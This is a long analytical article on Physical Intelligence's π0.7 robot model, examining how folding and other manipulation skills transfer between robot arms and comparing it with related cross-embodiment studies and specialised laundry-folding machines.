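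Comparing π0.7 with a version whose training included folding data from the UR5e pair would show how much the missing data mattered. If that version succeeded 95% of the time, transfer from other robots would have left a substantial gap, which a company could close by recording demonstrations. If the rate stayed near 80%, the arms and grippers themselves would probably be the limit. A series of such models, trained with one, five and twenty hours of UR5e folding, would be better still, because it would show how many hours of work the light robot's data had saved.

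The success rate of practiced operators would give the model a target, but it would not be a comparison at equal inexperience. The company could have extended the study by giving each operator another ten attempts and plotting the success rate after each one. Seeing when, if ever, the operators became clearly better than π0.7 would be more informative than the single average.

A simple program would also make a good comparison. Since the shirt always begins flat, software could find its outline in the camera image, calculate three fold lines and move the grippers along fixed paths. If this program scored most of the six points on the UR5e pair, the shirt test would be too easy to show much about learned skill. If it often missed the hem or dropped the cloth, that would be good evidence that the network was adjusting to what the fabric did.

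## Other robot pairs, and how the movements changed

The company tested π0.7 on four other tasks for which there were no recordings from the target robot. In all four, the robot picks things up and puts them somewhere else, which takes less precision than folding. Ai and colleagues ran the two preceding models, π0.5 and π0.6, on the same tasks, so the results also show how transfer between robots changed over a year of development.

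### Four tasks that need less precision

In "Table Setting", the robot takes a placemat, a cup, plates, a napkin and utensils out of a bin and lays a table. It earns one point, out of a total of seven, for each item it places sensibly, and can lose a point for a badly wrong placement. The recordings came from several types of robot, including mobile and single-arm ones, and the test ran on the light static pair.

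Ai and colleagues consider this the most favorable case, because the network can learn from recordings of different robots doing the same job. If the fork ends up beside the plate in recordings from three different robots, that position is probably part of the task, while the differences in arm movement come from the robots. The target was also a familiar type of robot, and one of the company's single-arm robots uses the same kind of arm. If that robot supplied some of the table-setting recordings, the network had already learned how one such arm sets a table.

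For the next two tests, all the recordings came from the UR5e pair, and the target was again the light static pair. "Bag in Backpack" is scored out of three, with one point each for picking up a pouch, grasping the backpack and putting the pouch inside. In "Organize Tupperware", the robot nests three plastic containers of different sizes and stacks their lids, earning one point per container and one per lid.

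"Shirt Bagging" tests transfer in the other direction, from the light pair of arms to a single UR5e. The robot has to put two shirts into a brown grocery bag, earning one point for picking up each shirt and another for getting it fully inside. The single-arm setup has one fewer camera and takes 7 numbers per command instead of 14, so half of each recorded command has no counterpart on it. The company's description of the task also allows step-by-step instructions that have to change at the right moment. If a person made those changes, the score partly reflects that person's timing.

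The scores are in a bar chart, and the table follows the authors' description of them in words.

| Test | Source of the recordings | Target robot | Points | π0.5 | π0.6 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table Setting | Several robot types | Light static pair | 7 | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Bag in Backpack | UR5e pair | Light static pair | 3 | Very poor | Strong | Strong |
| Organize Tupperware | UR5e pair | Light static pair | 6 | Very poor | Strong | Strong |
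| Shirt Bagging | Light static pair | Single UR5e | 4 | Well behind π0.7 | Well behind π0.7 | Clearly best |

### Where the three models separate

π0.5 is the oldest of the three. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the announcement from April of that year, presents the central problem as getting a robot to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. The model could also cope with a new robot when several others had supplied the recordings. It did very poorly when they all came from the larger UR5e pair.

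π0.6 did well on the backpack and the containers, although it had neither π0.7's memory of earlier camera frames nor its subgoal images. Those additions therefore can't be necessary for moving a simple task from the UR5e pair to the light one. They may have helped with Shirt Bagging, where π0.7 had a clear lead, but its training data and prompts had changed as well.

More varied training data may be one reason for the jump from π0.5 to π0.6. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues studied how much a robot model gains from recordings of people. They tested four situations that appeared only in the human recordings. Adding those recordings helped only once the robot data used in earlier training was varied enough. If transfer between robots has a similar threshold, π0.5 may have been below it for the backpack and the containers,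 and π0.6 above it. But the differences between a human hand and a gripper are not the same as those between a UR5e and a light arm, so transfer between robots may not have such a threshold.

π0.5 may also have scored poorly because it had no examples of these tasks on any robot, rather than because it failed to transfer what it had learned. Ai and colleagues don't say, in describing these tests, whether all three models learned from the same backpack and container recordings, and the company may have made those recordings after it trained π0.5. A list of the recordings used to train each model would settle this.

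### The same two robots in both directions

The four tests support the claim that π0.7 transfers skills better than its predecessors when transfer is hard. They are weaker evidence that differences between the robots make transfer hard, because the task, the direction of transfer and the number of source robots also change from test to test.

The backpack and container tests use the same two robots as the folding test, but the skills transfer in the opposite direction, from the UR5e pair to the light pair. π0.6 did well on these tests but was significantly worse than π0.7 at folding. Because the physical difference between the robots is the same in both directions, the explanation must involve the direction of transfer, the task or both.

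The direction of transfer matters because the network was trained on the light type of arm in a great many tasks, but had far fewer recordings from which to learn how the UR5e arms respond. Reach, however, favors transfer to the UR5e pair. A long arm can get to most of the places that a shorter one reached in a recording, but a shorter arm may have to find another way to do what the long one did. Since the shorter arms did well with the backpack and the containers, their limited reach was evidently not a serious obstacle in those tasks.

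Some tasks also require more precision than others. A pouch can land anywhere in a backpack and still count, but a gripper that misses the hem of a shirt by a centimeter fails to pick it up. The scoring adds to the problem, because half of the points in Shirt Bagging are for picking up the shirts. A robot that lifted both and dropped them next to the bag would still score 50%.

*PointPilot* (2026) contains a cleaner comparison. Its model predicts how points on an object should move in three dimensions, and separate software converts those predictions into commands for a particular robot. The source robot is always ALOHA, a light two-armed research robot, and the target is either an ARX or a Piper, with no demonstrations from either. The tests run in simulation, with 100 trials per task. Because the source robot and the task stay the same, a difference in results between the two targets can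 be attributed to the robots themselves.

PointPilot's success rate at grabbing a roller was 98% on ALOHA, 85% on ARX and 79% on Piper. X-VLA, an existing VLA, scored 100%, 79% and 21% on the same robots. On the bottle-shaking task, the two models were only 3 percentage points apart on ARX but 34 apart on Piper. Testing only on ARX would have suggested that the models transferred about equally well. Similarly, the difference between the π models was hard to see on Table Setting but clear on Shirt Bagging.

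The task can matter as much as the robot. *SkelWAM* (2026) tested a single model, also built for zero-shot transfer, on ten target robots and found an average success rate of 43.3% over 1,000 trials. The rate was about 61% for two groups of tasks but 15% and 18% for the other two. Averages for different types of robot varied less, from 38% for arms with more joints than they need to 59% for a continuum arm, which bends along its whole length.

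The UR5e reached only 13%. Few people would guess from the robots' appearance that an ordinary industrial arm would be so much harder to transfer to than a mechanical trunk, so any ranking of robot pairs by how different they seem, including the company's, calls for caution. Ai and colleagues describe Shirt Bagging as having the largest gap of the four tests, which is reasonable given the missing arm, but they don't measure the gap.

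The company could separate some of these factors with its own robots. To measure how much the variety of sources helped, it could retrain π0.7 with table-setting recordings from only one type of robot and see how far the score fell on the light pair. That test would need no new recordings. Testing the effect of direction would take more work, because the company would need recordings of the backpack task on the light pair and would have to train a model on those alone.

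### From a tilted grasp to a vertical one

A gripper has very little to close on when a shirt lies flat. On the light robot, operators often tilt the gripper to hold the fabric against the table so it can't slide away before they lift it. On the UR5e pair, π0.7 instead pinches the cloth from straight above.

Ai and colleagues give several reasons why the larger robot needs a different method, namely the shape of its arms, their position at the sides of the table, and the shape of its gripper and fingers. Clearance is probably part of this. Suppose the fingertips are 25 cm from the last large joint of the arm. With a vertical gripper, that joint stays 25 cm above the table. With the gripper tilted by 45°, it comes down to

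- 25 cm × cos 45° = 17.7 cm

A slim arm can spare those 7 cm more easily than a bulky one. Pressing on the table may also be riskier with the UR5e, because its controller keeps pushing the arm against the tabletop if the network sets a target slightly too low. A vertical pinch can go wrong in the same way, but it doesn't depend on pressing.

It isn't known how much the new grasp contributed to the folding result. Ai and colleagues show pictures of the grasp, but they don't count how many grasps were vertical or compare them with tilted ones on the UR5e. Their judgement that the vertical grasp suits the arm better is plausible, but it is based on the arm's geometry and on the folding having mostly worked.

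### Bagging a shirt without a second arm

The change is easier to see in Shirt Bagging. On the light pair, operators use one arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in. The single UR5e picks up the shirt and lowers it into the bag from above, with nothing holding the bag.

Ai and colleagues attribute this to the UR5e's greater height and reach. A rough calculation shows why that would help. Suppose the bag is 43 cm tall and stands 40 cm from the arm's shoulder, which is level with the table. Directly over the bag, an arm with reach R can then get its end to a height of √(R² − 40²) above the table:

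- stand-in for the light arm: √(70² − 40²) = 57 cm, or 14 cm above the rim
- UR5e: √(85² − 40²) = 75 cm, or 32 cm above the rim

The gripper and the hanging shirt have to fit into that space. With 14 cm, much of the shirt would still hang below the rim and catch on the side of the bag, so it helps if another arm pulls the opening wider. With 32 cm, a bunched-up shirt has a reasonable chance of clearing the rim. The real light arm may be longer than the stand-in, but Ai and colleagues describe it as significantly shorter than the UR5e.

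### Did the network discover these movements?

Ai and colleagues say, reasonably, that π0.7 discovered both strategies and that these go beyond copying the source robot. The only recordings that showed how to fold a shirt often used a tilted grasp. A UR5e can also tilt its gripper, so the network could have copied that grasp with poor results. Instead it used a grasp that suits the arm, although no one had demonstrated that grasp for this task or corrected the network during training on the UR5e pair.

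A grasp taken unchanged from another task would not have been enough for folding. To pinch a single layer of cotton from above, the fingers have to stop almost exactly at the tabletop, while fingers closing on a mug have several centimeters to spare. The rest of the fold also had to work with the new grasp, because fabric hangs differently from a vertical gripper than from a tilted one, and the arms still had to lay the edge down along the right line.

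But the network may have learned both movements from the UR5e's recordings of other tasks. Coming down from above is a natural way to pick things up when clearing a table or packing a bag. If most of the UR5e recordings show vertical grasps, the network would have learned to pick things up this way with these arms, whatever the object. It would then have learned where to grasp the shirt from the light robot's recordings and at what angle from the UR5e's own.

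This explanation is better supported for the bag. In October 2024, the company's first model controlled a single UR5e that packed groceries, and *π0* reports an average score of 0.786 out of 1 for it. That model's training data included grocery bagging. There was no second arm to hold the bag, so the operators must have placed the items with one arm. If those recordings are still in the training data, which seems likely, the network had examples of the same type of arm putting objects into a grocery bag and only had to do the same with a shirt.

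π0.7 also had to use a one-armed method, because the robot had no second arm to hold the bag open. "Discovered" seems too strong a word for the method itself, but π0.7 can get credit for making it work on something as floppy as a shirt, which the earlier models did much less well.

The reason for the vertical grasp is less clear. The UR5e pair could have used either grasp, so the network's use of the vertical one needs an explanation. It may have adjusted the grasp to the arm and the fabric, or it may have applied the arm's usual grasp to a shirt. Both explanations fit, and in either case no folding recording on this robot had shown the network how to handle cloth this way. The Decoder regards whether a model generalises, remixes known skills or retrieves similar examples as the central problem in evaluating such models. Applying the arm's usual grasp would count as remixing, which is still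 useful when the alternative is to record hours of new demonstrations.

The company probably has the data to find out, because its recordings contain the joint angles, from which software can calculate the gripper's tilt at each grasp. If nearly all grasps in the UR5e recordings were within a few degrees of vertical, habit would be enough to explain the vertical grasps on cloth. If the angles varied widely and π0.7 still used vertical grasps for cloth, the case for discovery would be much stronger.

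Ai and colleagues don't report how the ten operators who folded shirts on the UR5e pair held the gripper. These operators were used to folding on the light robot. If they also switched to vertical grasps within three attempts, the shape of the arms probably makes that choice fairly obvious. If they kept tilting the gripper, π0.7 was using a method that experienced people hadn't found in the same test.

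Videos of the backpack and container tests are also worth checking, because in those tests the task recordings came from the UR5e and the target was the light pair. If π0.7 went back to tilting the gripper on the light arms, even for objects the UR5e had always picked up vertically, that would suggest it keeps a separate grasping style for each robot.

A more demanding test would use an object that the UR5e's usual grasp can't pick up, such as a thin tray wider than the gripper can open. Fingers coming straight down can't grip it, so the robot has to approach the edge at an angle. The company could record this task only on the light robot and then test π0.7 on the UR5e pair. If most grasps in the UR5e recordings are vertical and π0.7 still tilted the gripper to pick up the tray, a habit learned from those recordings could not explain the tilt.

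## Why a skill can move between bodies: explanations and other experiments

The skill may have moved between robots because π0.7 combined UR5e movements from other tasks with folding from other robots. This would explain much of the result if the model applied the UR5e's usual grasp to a shirt. Another possible explanation is that varied training led the network to process the same situation similarly on different robots. A third is that the generated pictures conveyed the task in a form that depends little on the robot's body, as in Physical Intelligence's "visual analogy" account.

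### What each explanation predicts

If the joining explanation is right, π0.7 needs the UR5e recordings because only they show how to move those arms. It should therefore fail on any arm missing from its training data, no matter how much folding data it has from other robots. More UR5e recordings should improve its folding on the UR5e even if none of them show cloth, especially if they show precise grasps.

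According to the shared-representation explanation, after enough varied training, the numbers a network computes between input and output might be nearly the same whether the gripper just above the hem belongs to a light arm or a UR5e. The network could then use what it learned about folding on one robot to fold with the other. If this explanation is right, transfer should be poor after narrow training and improve with variety. The network should also have some success on an arm it has never controlled.

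If the pictures convey the task, they should help more on an unfamiliar robot than on a familiar one. Other descriptions that depend little on the robot's body, such as words about the movement, should also help.

These explanations can hold together, and joining even requires some shared representation. A much simplified network shows why:

- z = f(images, instruction)
- commands = g(z, robot)

Here f interprets the scene, z is the resulting representation, and g turns z into commands for a particular robot. The light robot's recordings can train f to work out the next step in folding a shirt, and the UR5e's other tasks can train g to move UR5e arms. But this works only if f produces similar values of z for both robots. Otherwise, when the UR5e folds, g receives values of z unlike any in its training. A goal picture could reduce this problem by supplying some of the information in z directly.

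The role of the pictures is the only explanation that Ai and colleagues tested on the folding task itself. π0.7 folded better with the pictures but could also fold without them, so they can't be the whole explanation. Evidence on joining and shared representations has to come from experiments with other models and tasks. The three most relevant studies each share at least one author with the π0.7 paper, so they are not fully independent of it.

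### Matching recordings from two robots

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, examined which recordings from other robots help most. They took π0.5 and trained it further on an even mix of 50 demonstrations from the target robot and recordings from other robots. The network and the training procedure stayed the same throughout, so they could attribute differences in the results to the choice of recordings. They compared three degrees of matching between robots:

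- unpaired recordings, which have at most the name of the task in common
- task-paired recordings, in which both robots do the same job with the same objects in the same starting positions
- trajectory-paired recordings, in which the robots also do the job in the same way

Yang and colleagues matched trajectories with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of a recording until corresponding moments line up. If one arm grasps a mug after two seconds and another after four, the method pairs the two grasps.

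In a simulated kitchen, more variety in camera positions and scene appearance steadily improved performance on the target robot, by 17% on average. More variety in arms and grippers raised success only from 42% to 44%. For differences in arms and grippers, paired recordings outperformed unpaired ones by an average of 23 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that training on more arms isn't enough for the network to reconcile the commands of different arms. In the simplified network above, extra robots give g more cases to learn, but only paired recordings push the values of z for different robots together, because both robots in a pair are in the same situation and need to do the same thing next.

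The pattern held on real robots. Adding trajectory pairs to Open X-Embodiment, a large open collection of recordings, raised success by an average of 22.5% according to the paper's abstract, or 25% according to its results section. In an experiment closer to the folding test, Yang and colleagues tried to transfer two tasks from BRIDGE, an open dataset, to other robots. With the BRIDGE recordings alone, the success rate was always 0%. Adding paired recordings raised it to as much as 75% for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65% for stacking one block on another. In a second, less familiar setting, the best rates were 50% and 40%.

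The paired recordings contained movements similar to those in the strawberry task, which probably made that task easier. Stacking tolerates less error, and its lower scores fit the idea that precision is harder to transfer. Folding a shirt requires even more precision than stacking.

These experiments are not zero-shot, because the network trained on 50 demonstrations from the target robot. The paper is also inconsistent about what those demonstrations showed. According to its problem statement, they did not come directly from the test task, but its overview of the experiments describes a robot performing the same task "with only a few target examples". Only the first description would match π0.7's situation, where the target robot's recordings showed other tasks.

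The study suggests that, for π0.7, plenty of folding and UR5e data might not be enough if nothing connected the two. Ai and colleagues don't mention deliberately pairing recordings, but their data may contain looser matches. For example, Physical Intelligence has recorded both a UR5 and light ARX arms clearing tables, which would show both robots picking up plates and trash, though not necessarily in the same positions or with the same movements. If these recordings helped connect the two robots, removing them should hurt UR5e folding more than removing an equal amount of UR5e data on tasks no other robot had done.

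### Learning from people and from a UR5

The small effect of extra arms in simulation seems to conflict with Physical Intelligence's finding that transfer from people to robots improves with varied training. Kareer and colleagues treated a person as one more body. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while they worked. Software tracked their hands and converted the movements into the format used for a robot's gripper. The researchers collected 14 hours of recordings across four tasks, mixed them equally with recordings of the most similar robot tasks, and trained π0.5 further on the mixture.

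In the egg test, for example, the robot data covered packing eggs into a carton, but only people had demonstrated sorting them by color into two cartons.

| Test | What only people had shown | Robot data alone | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

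Kareer and colleagues then repeated the tests with models whose earlier training had been more or less varied. The models had trained on no robot data, or on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task. Human recordings did not help at none or 25%, but clearly helped at 75% and 100%. On the dresser test, they brought no gain up to 50% and may even have done harm.

All of these steps used static and mobile robots with ARX arms, the same kind as the target. Only one further step added recordings from other types of robot, and it improved transfer again. Much of the benefit therefore came before any new robot bodies were added, which resolves most of the conflict with the simulated kitchen experiment. Training on many tasks and scenes may prepare a network to learn from a different body, even if adding many bodies without connections between them does little. The experiments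 also differ in scale, since Yang and colleagues added a small set of recordings to a model already trained on many robots, which may have left less to gain.

Kareer and colleagues also plotted the representations with t-SNE, a method that turns long lists of numbers into points on a flat map and is designed to keep similar lists close together. Without earlier robot training, human and robot recordings formed separate groups. As that training became more varied, the groups overlapped more.

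The shared-representation explanation predicts this overlap, but finding it doesn't establish that it caused the transfer. Varied training could improve both overlap and transfer independently. A t-SNE map can also distort distances, so two groups that look mixed may still be easy to separate in the network's original representation. The explanation would be more convincing if the amount of overlap predicted which tasks transferred well.

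One comparison in the study used arms much like those in the folding test. Kareer and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations of table clearing on a UR5, about seven and a half hours of data, and tested whether they helped a robot with ARX arms. The demonstrations helped about as much as human recordings did, but recordings from the ARX robot itself helped more. The transfer was from the heavier arm to the lighter one, so the result gives little evidence about how hard the other direction is. It suggests that data from another body can replace only part of the data from the target robot.

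In the strictest version of the joining explanation, the other body contributes only a plan, such as which side of the shirt to fold first, and the target robot's own data supplies all the movement. Kareer and colleagues could test this on the spice and dresser tasks, where the model first chose a written step and then produced the movement for it. Human recordings worked best when both parts trained on them. When only the part that chose the steps had trained on them, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by reaching for a bottle already on the tray. When only the movement part had trained on them, the other part kept choosing the step of picking up a bottle after the robot had picked it up.

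The folding recordings could have taught π0.7 about movement as well as the order of the folds. The path of a hem through the air, for instance, depends more on the cloth than on the arm. π0.7 could have learned that path from the light robot and the joint commands needed to follow it from UR5e recordings.

### Movements described in words

A network can also have some success with an arm that was missing from its training data. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained the backbone of a VLA to describe each movement in ordinary language, such as "move forward 5 cm" or "tilt forward 45 degrees". Software wrote these descriptions from the recorded path of the gripper. A separate action expert learned the precise commands, as in π0.7, and only this expert moved the robot.

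The reasoning is that a vision-language model has already learned what "forward" means, but not what an arbitrary code for a motor command means. Half of the descriptions gave directions relative to the robot's base, and half relative to the gripper.

Zha and colleagues tested the resulting model, LAP-3B, on three set-ups that were not in its training data: a YAM arm, a Kinova arm, and a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera. Each robot did two tasks, with 20 trials per task. The model's average success rate across the 120 trials was more than 50%. If the trials were independent, a rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. Several publicly available VLAs, including a version of π0.5, scored zero on the new robots.

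Those public models had trained on different data, so Zha and colleagues also trained their own copy of π0.5 on LAP-3B's recordings, with the same network design. The main difference was that the copy's backbone learned to predict FAST tokens instead of words. On the new robots, LAP-3B was about twice as successful as the strongest comparison model, a gain of roughly 30 percentage points. On a familiar robot, it led the π0.5 copy by only about 15 points.

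The copy also used gripper commands, so a common command format is not enough for good transfer. Physical Intelligence similarly found that switching its earlier models from joint to gripper commands made little difference. The command format seems to have mattered less than what the backbone had to learn about each movement.

Internal measurements are consistent with LAP-3B's higher success rate. On a t-SNE map, its representations of new and familiar robots overlapped more than the π0.5 copy's did. Its average error in predicting the commands of new robots was 0.151, compared with 0.168 for the copy. The error was only about 10% lower, but the difference in success was far larger. One likely reason is that a small improvement in accuracy can determine whether the fingers close on an object or beside it.

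LAP-3B's results count against any version of the joining explanation in which a network always needs recordings from the target arm. They also support a broader version of the picture explanation, because the benefit came from describing movement in a form that many bodies can share. Zha and colleagues also trained the model to produce a description of the movement that led from one image to another. This training improved success on two of the new robots, and the task is close to what π0.7 has to do when it receives a goal picture.

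But the tasks were fairly simple. The model picked up objects, poured from a bowl, pulled a tissue from a box and put a flat towel into a basket. To fold a towel, it first needed demonstrations from the target robot. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested fine manipulation of soft objects, and all their robots had one arm. Recordings from the target robot may be important for folding a towel even if they are not needed for moving one. π0.7's success at a harder task is less surprising because it had such recordings, although none of folding.

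Researchers have tried other ways to make a skill depend less on the robot. Zha and colleagues describe RDT2, an earlier system reported to transfer zero-shot to new arms, but only to those with the same gripper design and wrist-camera arrangement as the data-collection equipment. *Cloak* (2026) proposes masking the gripper from the VLA. This is almost the opposite of π0.7's approach, in which the generated pictures show the target robot's gripper in the desired position. If hiding the gripper improves transfer, its appearance must help tie a skill to one robot.

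*GALA* (2026) and *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) instead use latent actions, which are codes for movement that a network learns for itself. These codes could serve the same purpose as LAP's phrases without being limited to what a short sentence can express. According to Zha and colleagues, earlier methods of this type usually needed further training on each new robot.

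### Motion transfer at Google DeepMind

Before Physical Intelligence's laundry test, Google DeepMind tested the same kind of combination of robot and task. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents a single model for three robots, all included in its training data: the two-armed research robot ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and the humanoid Apollo. For the transfer tests, the developers chose tasks that they had recorded only on a different robot.

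Models trained on one robot did poorly on these tests. The best results came from training on data from all three robots with a recipe called Motion Transfer, which is meant to align the robots' movements and bring out what they have in common. The developers report completed tasks as well as partial progress. They also alternated between the competing models on the same robot, which reduces the risk that a change in lighting or a worn gripper favors one of them.

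The effect depended on how much data each robot already had:

- ALOHA had a large dataset. Adding other robots' data did little by itself, but Motion Transfer made it more useful.
- The Franka pair had a moderate amount. Both the extra data and Motion Transfer helped.
- Apollo had little. It gained the most from the extra data, but Motion Transfer added less than on the other robots.

The developers suspect that the recipe works less well on Apollo because a humanoid differs so much from the other two robots. But the amount of data and the body shape changed together, so the tests can't separate their effects. Physical Intelligence's UR5e pair would help separate them, because it has relatively little data but is much closer in shape to the source robot than a humanoid is. On this evidence, other robots' recordings should be especially valuable for it.

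These tests show that π0.7 was not the first model to perform a task on a familiar robot using data from another robot. The folding result adds a task that requires two arms to handle cloth precisely, and a comparison with experienced people.

Google DeepMind's July 2026 release, Gemini Robotics 2, mainly added whole-body control of humanoids, greater dexterity and cooperation between robots, but one of its three models is also relevant to transfer. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes this model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. It inherits the Motion Transfer techniques, and the company showed it on robots with very different shapes, sensors and numbers of joints. This is few-shot transfer because the model receives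 data from the new robot before it performs on that robot.

The main Gemini Robotics 2 model can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. Parada presents these tasks as examples of dexterity and doesn't state that the model learned them from another robot. The announcement contains no success rates. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that, by the company's own numbers, the robots still struggle with the most delicate work and are slow at it.

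### Xiaomi's hand-held grippers

For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi started with more than 100,000 hours of movements recorded without a robot arm, while people carried out tasks with hand-held grippers in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. It then trained the model on about 10,000 further hours, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots.

The model expresses each arm command as the gripper's future position and orientation relative to where the gripper is now. The same numbers therefore describe a 5 cm forward move for a hand-held gripper, an arm at the edge of a table and an arm at its side. This avoids the quarter-turn problem of measuring positions from each arm's base.

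In the first stage, the prompts describe how the scene should change, for example where an object should end up. Another AI model wrote these descriptions from short clips of each recording. They work rather like π0.7's goal pictures, since the network must find a movement that produces a stated result. The second stage teaches the network to follow ordinary instructions and control real robots.

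Xiaomi tested the effect of scale by training on different fractions of a 20,000-hour set. More data led to smaller errors in predicting movements, and the improvement carried over to robots working in unfamiliar surroundings. Enlarging the network had a weaker effect than adding data. Movement data from a hand-held device can therefore help robot arms, at least after the network has also been trained on many hours of robot data.

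On its project page, Xiaomi Robotics says *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) works "out of the box" in new surroundings and with new objects, but it doesn't claim that the robot is new. For new tasks, Xiaomi trained the model further on demonstrations. With an average of less than 10 hours per task, it succeeded in 75% of trials across phone packing, printer refilling, laundry loading and box packing, compared with 40% for π0.5. With an average of less than 40 hours, the rates were 85% and 53%. These are good results for learning new tasks quickly, but the experiments didn't test whether a task can move to a robot that has no data for it.

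### Comparing the zero-shot claims

The 2023 project Open X-Embodiment pooled recordings from many laboratories, which made much of this work possible. It helped establish that training on several robots can improve a model. However, the Gemini Robotics 1.5 paper notes that few experiments had then shown a skill moving to another robot without examples from that robot. Researchers have since used "zero-shot" and similar phrases for quite different tests.

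The table includes few-shot systems for comparison, along with PointPilot's simulated tests.

| System or study | Was the target robot in training? | Was the task in training? | How dexterous were the tasks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, folding shirts | Yes, with other tasks | Only on other robots | High: two arms fold a flat T-shirt | 80% success with pictures |
| *Gemini Robotics 1.5* | Yes | Only on another robot | Varied manipulation tasks | Much better than training on one robot |
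| LAP-3B, from Zha and colleagues | No | Probably similar tasks on other robots | Low to moderate: picking up, sorting, pouring | Over 50% success |
| PointPilot, in simulation | No | Yes, on the source robot | Low: for example, grabbing a roller | 79% and 85% for the roller on two new robots |
| Kareer and colleagues | Yes, extensively | Related tasks on the robot; the new element only from people | Moderate: tidying, clearing, sorting eggs | Scores of 50% to 78% |
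| Yang and colleagues, BRIDGE tasks | Yes, 50 demonstrations | Yes, on the source robot; unclear for the target | Low to moderate: placing and stacking | Up to 75% and 65% success |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Yes, typically under 200 examples | Not stated | Varied tasks on two-armed robots | No success rate |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, before further training | Yes, over 7,200 hours of company robot data | Probably similar tasks in other surroundings | Varied household tasks | Improves with more hand-held data |

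The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks and scoring differ. π0.7 has the most demanding zero-shot task in the table, but LAP-3B and PointPilot had to control robots that were completely new to them. No system in the table combines a new robot with a task as precise as folding. Such a result would be much stronger evidence that a skill can transfer between bodies than the UR5e folding is, because the network could not have used data from the target robot's other tasks to learn how its arms move.

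Joining seems the most likely explanation for much of π0.7's folding. The recordings it needed existed for both halves, and the vertical grasps are consistent with it. Joining probably also required representations that matched well enough across the two robots. Varied tasks and accidental pairs could have produced that match. The pictures then improved a transfer that already worked to some extent.

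Physical Intelligence could check this account better by retraining π0.7 without its UR5e recordings, then testing both the new version and the original with and without goal pictures. If the retrained version failed to fold laundry either way, joining would be the best explanation. If it could fold without pictures, shared representations would have to be much stronger than the current evidence suggests. If it could fold only with pictures, they would be providing information that the network could not supply itself. That last result would count only if the company also retrained the image generator without UR5e recordings, because its pictures could otherwise still contain grasps learned from that robot.

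## What the result changes for putting robots to work

Ai and colleagues propose putting the folding result to use by recording a skill on light, cheap arms that people can steer easily, then running it on heavy industrial arms, where demonstrations are much harder and more expensive to collect. People usually teach a robot a task by steering it through that task hundreds of times, a visitor to Physical Intelligence told Scientific American. If one set of recordings could serve several kinds of heavy robot, a company would pay for that labor only once.

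The shirt test covers a small part of this proposal. A UR5e can lift 5 kg, which is modest for an industrial arm, and a T-shirt weighs a small fraction of that. Companies often buy heavy arms to move heavy things, but an operator can't use a light arm to demonstrate lifting a load beyond its limit. The operator could record the task with an empty crate and have the heavy arm lift a full one, but a full crate tips and swings differently. The proposal makes most sense when a factory wants the heavy arm for its reach or durability, or already owns it.

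A company would probably still have to record its heavy arms doing something, since π0.7 had recordings of the UR5e pair doing other tasks. The company could record easy tasks, such as putting objects into a bag, and the same recordings could support many later skills.

### Practice without an operator

A robot that can already fold most shirts can also produce its own training data, so nobody would have to teleoperate the heavy arms to get more recordings. Ai and colleagues mention this as a second benefit of transfer.

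If the UR5e pair took two minutes per shirt and worked for 18 hours at an 80% success rate, it would record 540 attempts, including about 432 good folds and 108 failures. An operator steering the arms at the same pace would need 18 hours, a little over two eight-hour days, to record as many. The robot would still need some help, because each trial in the test began with a flat shirt. If a person took 15 seconds to lay out each one, 540 shirts would take two and a quarter hours. A person or software would also have to judge the folds to label the recordings correctly for quality.

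Training on more of the same folds may not improve the network much, but reinforcement learning could make better use of the failed attempts. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that uses reinforcement learning to speed up precise tasks with a few hours of data. Ai and colleagues list reinforcement learning on the new task and step-by-step spoken coaching as future work. They report no such training for folding on the UR5e pair.

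### Why 80% is too low for a laundry

The gap between a success rate of 80% and the 90% or more that π0.7 reaches on many familiar tasks is large in practice, because a laundry folds many items in a row. If every shirt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of folding 20 shirts without a failure is p²⁰, which is about 1% when p is 80% and 12% when p is 90%.

| Success rate per shirt | Chance of 20 shirts without a failure | Average failures in 20 shirts |
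|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 0.1 |

Real failures tend to cluster, for example because one load contains a lot of slippery fabric. Suppose half the loads are easy, with 95% success per shirt, and half are hard, with 65%. The average is still 80%, but about 18% of loads would finish without a failure. The hard loads would average seven failures each, so somebody would still have to stand by.

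Robots built for a single laundry job already reach the bottom row of the table. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French start-up Gobano Robotics that picked white towels from a heap and folded them for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. The company reports a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's throughput. An earlier system from Dyna Robotics folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate at 60% of human throughput, according to The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours*. heise online reports that Dyna's robots work up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries.

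Towels and napkins are simpler to fold than shirts, and neither company claims to have transferred the skill from a different robot. Their results show what a customer can expect from a specialised machine, and π0.7's folding on the UR5e pair is well below that standard.

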